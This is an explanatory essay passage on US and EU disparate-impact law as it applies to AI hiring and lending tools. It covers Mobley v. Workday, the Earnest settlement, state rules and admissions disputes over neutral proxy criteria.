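On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC deleted its guidance on checking AI hiring tools for disparate impact.

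An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue over disparate impact. Students have less protection. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI disparate-impact rules.

The Department of Justice has taken a strict line on deliberate proxies. Its *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), a memorandum dated 29 July, calls a neutral criterion an unlawful proxy if an organisation selects it because it correlates with a protected trait, or uses it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. Its examples include requirements for "cultural competence", recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial make-up, and essays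 about overcoming obstacles when readers use them to favour a group.

The interviews and letters of recommendation that Corwin proposed would meet this definition, because he intended them to limit the number of Jewish students. A model that learned the same bias from old decisions probably would not, because nobody chose the criterion for that reason.

The memorandum also advises organisations to check neutral criteria for proxy effects before using them, and to document legitimate reasons for any that might correlate with a protected trait. This is good practice for screening models, but the department also warns that "intent to influence demographic representation" risks breaking the law. A developer who finds and removes a proxy, and records that the aim was to shrink a racial gap, could seem to have followed the advice while ignoring the warning.

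The recommendations are not binding. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *What You Need to Know* (2025) reports on a fact sheet in which several civil rights organisations argue that courts, not federal agencies, have the final say on what the statutes mean.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on screening software concerns Workday, whose programs many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in 2026, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that the judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate but let the case continue on disparate impact.

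Workday did not employ or reject anyone in the case, so Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. The court let his claims go ahead in July 2024 (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). If the theory succeeds, a software company could not avoid liability by saying its customers made the decisions.

The plaintiffs have had to explain how a tool that isn't given protected traits could discriminate. They point out that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which might have indicated his race. When Karvonen and Marks tested language models, a link to Morehouse helped candidates. An auditor would therefore have to test Workday's own tools to learn whether Morehouse counted for or against Mobley.

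Judge Rita Lin dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim in March 2026 because it contained "no factual allegations" about how the tools disadvantaged her. The plaintiffs then named career breaks and patterns of medical leave as likely inputs that could signal conditions such as cancer, according to HR Dive (2026). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June the judge let a claim based on such "proxy indicators" proceed.

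Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This unawareness defence doesn't answer a claim about career breaks.

Age has become the largest part of the case. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join together, and more than 15,000 have. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it does not. Employers can also defend against age claims more easily than race claims, since they need only show a reasonable factor other than age.

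On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Missing data on the protected trait also made Yale hard to check, and here it may help the defendant.

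Another of Workday's arguments resembles an ablation. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. But the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, count more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, so about 92 per cent of applications ended without an offer. Rejected applicants would therefore describe much the same experience at both sets of employers whether or not the tools were biased. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age at employers with the features on and off. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

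### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts. The state's Attorney General accused Earnest of failing to limit the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen customers (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the accusation was true.

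*Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that one disputed input was the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults for the college an applicant attended. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because earlier students at one of their colleges had defaulted more often. The rate probably helps to predict repayment, and a lender has a legitimate interest in predicting it. But to justify using the rate, the lender should show how much accuracy it adds to a model that already includes the applicant's own finances.

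ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest also used "knockout rules" in a three-stage process. An auditor who tested only the statistical model could miss applicants whom a fixed rule had already removed. The settlement requires Earnest to set up a detailed system for overseeing its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The attorney general relied on the state's consumer protection law as well as federal lending law, so other states could bring similar cases without waiting for federal agencies.

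### State and European rules

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait. This definition is much broader than the Justice Department's because it doesn't depend on intent. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. Four years is long enough for most lawsuits, but Synnott would have found nothing at Yale if it had kept its records for only that long.

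Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Colorado has passed a broader law, which the legislature postponed at least once. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the law would require employers using high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. It was then due to take effect at the end of June. Texas instead prohibits building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a gap between groups is not enough to prove that intent.

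In the European Union, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Intent doesn't matter. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but less than two metres up elsewhere. The company said residents of the district tampered with meters. The court told the Bulgarian judges to consider whether this was direct discrimination, even though the policy applied to a whole district rather than to named people. It added that even a legitimate aim would not justify the policy if the company had a less harmful way to protect its meters.

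The EU's AI Act adds a duty to check the data behind high-risk systems for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act is vague about how to do this, which leaves developers unsure how much checking is enough. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and college admission, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The ordinary law on indirect discrimination applies in the meantime.

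### Neutral criteria chosen to raise a group's share

The hardest dispute is about institutions that choose a neutral criterion in order to admit more members of an underrepresented group. In its 2023 ruling against Harvard, the Supreme Court ended most consideration of race in admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts allowed applicants to write about how race had affected their lives, but warned colleges not to use essays to rebuild the old system, because "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". He did not say whether a college could favour applicants who are poor or from certain neighbourhoods partly to increase racial diversity.

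A federal appeals court had considered a similar question a month earlier, in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top applicants from each local middle school. It also gave credit for factors such as family poverty. Application readers did not know the applicants' names or race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 per cent to 54 per cent in the first year.

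The parents who sued argued that the board chose the new rules to change the school's racial balance. Two board members had texted each other about an anti-Asian feel to some of the debate. The appeals court ruled for the board by two votes to one. Asian American students made up 49 per cent of applicants and still received 54 per cent of offers, so their selection rate was higher than that of all other applicants combined. The majority also found no intent to harm them.

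Justice Samuel Alito objected when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. He argued that the majority's reasoning would let officials deliberately hold back any group that was still doing better than the others. Yale shows why this objection is serious. If Jewish boys had made up 8 per cent of applicants and 10 per cent of the class, a comparison of selection rates would have cleared the college, even though Noyes was holding them to a higher standard. People who share Alito's view see little difference between choosing towns and schools to reduce one group's share and choosing them to increase another's, since somebody loses a place in either case. Admissions decisions at the University of California, Los Angeles, shifted towards traits correlated with race after a ban on racial preferences, which suggests that colleges do sometimes use neutral criteria this way.

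Defenders of such rules reply that all applicants face the same criteria and that nobody's race affects how readers treat them. They also doubt that each group's earlier share of admissions is a fair baseline, since using an exam that rewards expensive preparation was also a choice. And a strict ban on caring about how a rule changes group shares would prohibit reforms that almost everyone accepts. For example, when Yale dropped its limit on Jewish students in the 1960s, its officials presumably expected the Jewish share to rise, and some must have wanted it to.

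The defenders' case is strongest when an institution removes a rule that gave some applicants an advantage it cannot justify. Their case is weaker when the institution chooses a new criterion because it correlates with race and would have dropped it if the correlation had disappeared. Thomas Jefferson High School did some of both. An auditor can ask whether each new criterion serves another purpose, such as finding talented children at poor schools, and whether the institution would have wanted it without the correlation.

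### Whether impact rules lead to quotas

Critics also argue that disparate-impact law pushes employers towards quotas, a claim that Trump's executive order repeats. An employer who fears a lawsuit over a low ratio can hire enough people from the affected group to raise it. At the invented college, where the impact ratio is 0.76, replacing three N students with three J applicants would lift it to 0.81, above the four-fifths line. Removing the legacy preference instead would give 16 places to different people and upset the alumni.

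Quotas would be disparate treatment, so the critics argue that disparate-impact liability gives employers a reason to break another part of the law. New Haven, Yale's home city, for example, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact suit after no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, most of them white, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

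Supporters answer that a balanced total is not a defence. Connecticut once used a written test that a disproportionate number of Black employees failed, then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones from those who passed. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the employees who had failed could still challenge the test. A company can therefore still face a challenge after adjusting its totals, but it has a defence if it can justify its test, whatever its ratio.

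The risk of quotas seems greatest where regulators or the public look only at a ratio, and smaller where a plaintiff has to identify the practice that causes the gap. It is hard to know how often employers quietly adjust their numbers, since a company that did so would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

### Where legacy preference stands

No federal law specifically forbids colleges from favouring the children of alumni, and the 2023 Harvard ruling did not ban the practice. Justice Neil Gorsuch criticised such preferences in a separate opinion, noting that they mostly benefit white and wealthy applicants. The Education Department began investigating Harvard's preference that summer, after a complaint that it discriminated by race.

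A rejected applicant who sued under Title VI would have to prove intent, which *Feeney* makes difficult if a college can point to donations. Evidence about how a preference began might help. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote from people convicted of certain minor crimes. The rule did not mention race, but the convention's records showed that the delegates meant to disenfranchise Black citizens. Yale's papers from the 1920s are similar evidence. A college could reply, though, that later officials reviewed the preference and kept it for other reasons.

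Several states have banned legacy preferences without waiting for proof of intent. Colorado, Virginia and Illinois have banned them at public colleges, and Maryland and California have extended bans to private ones. California's took effect in September 2025. Stanford decided to keep its preference and withdraw from the state's student aid programme.
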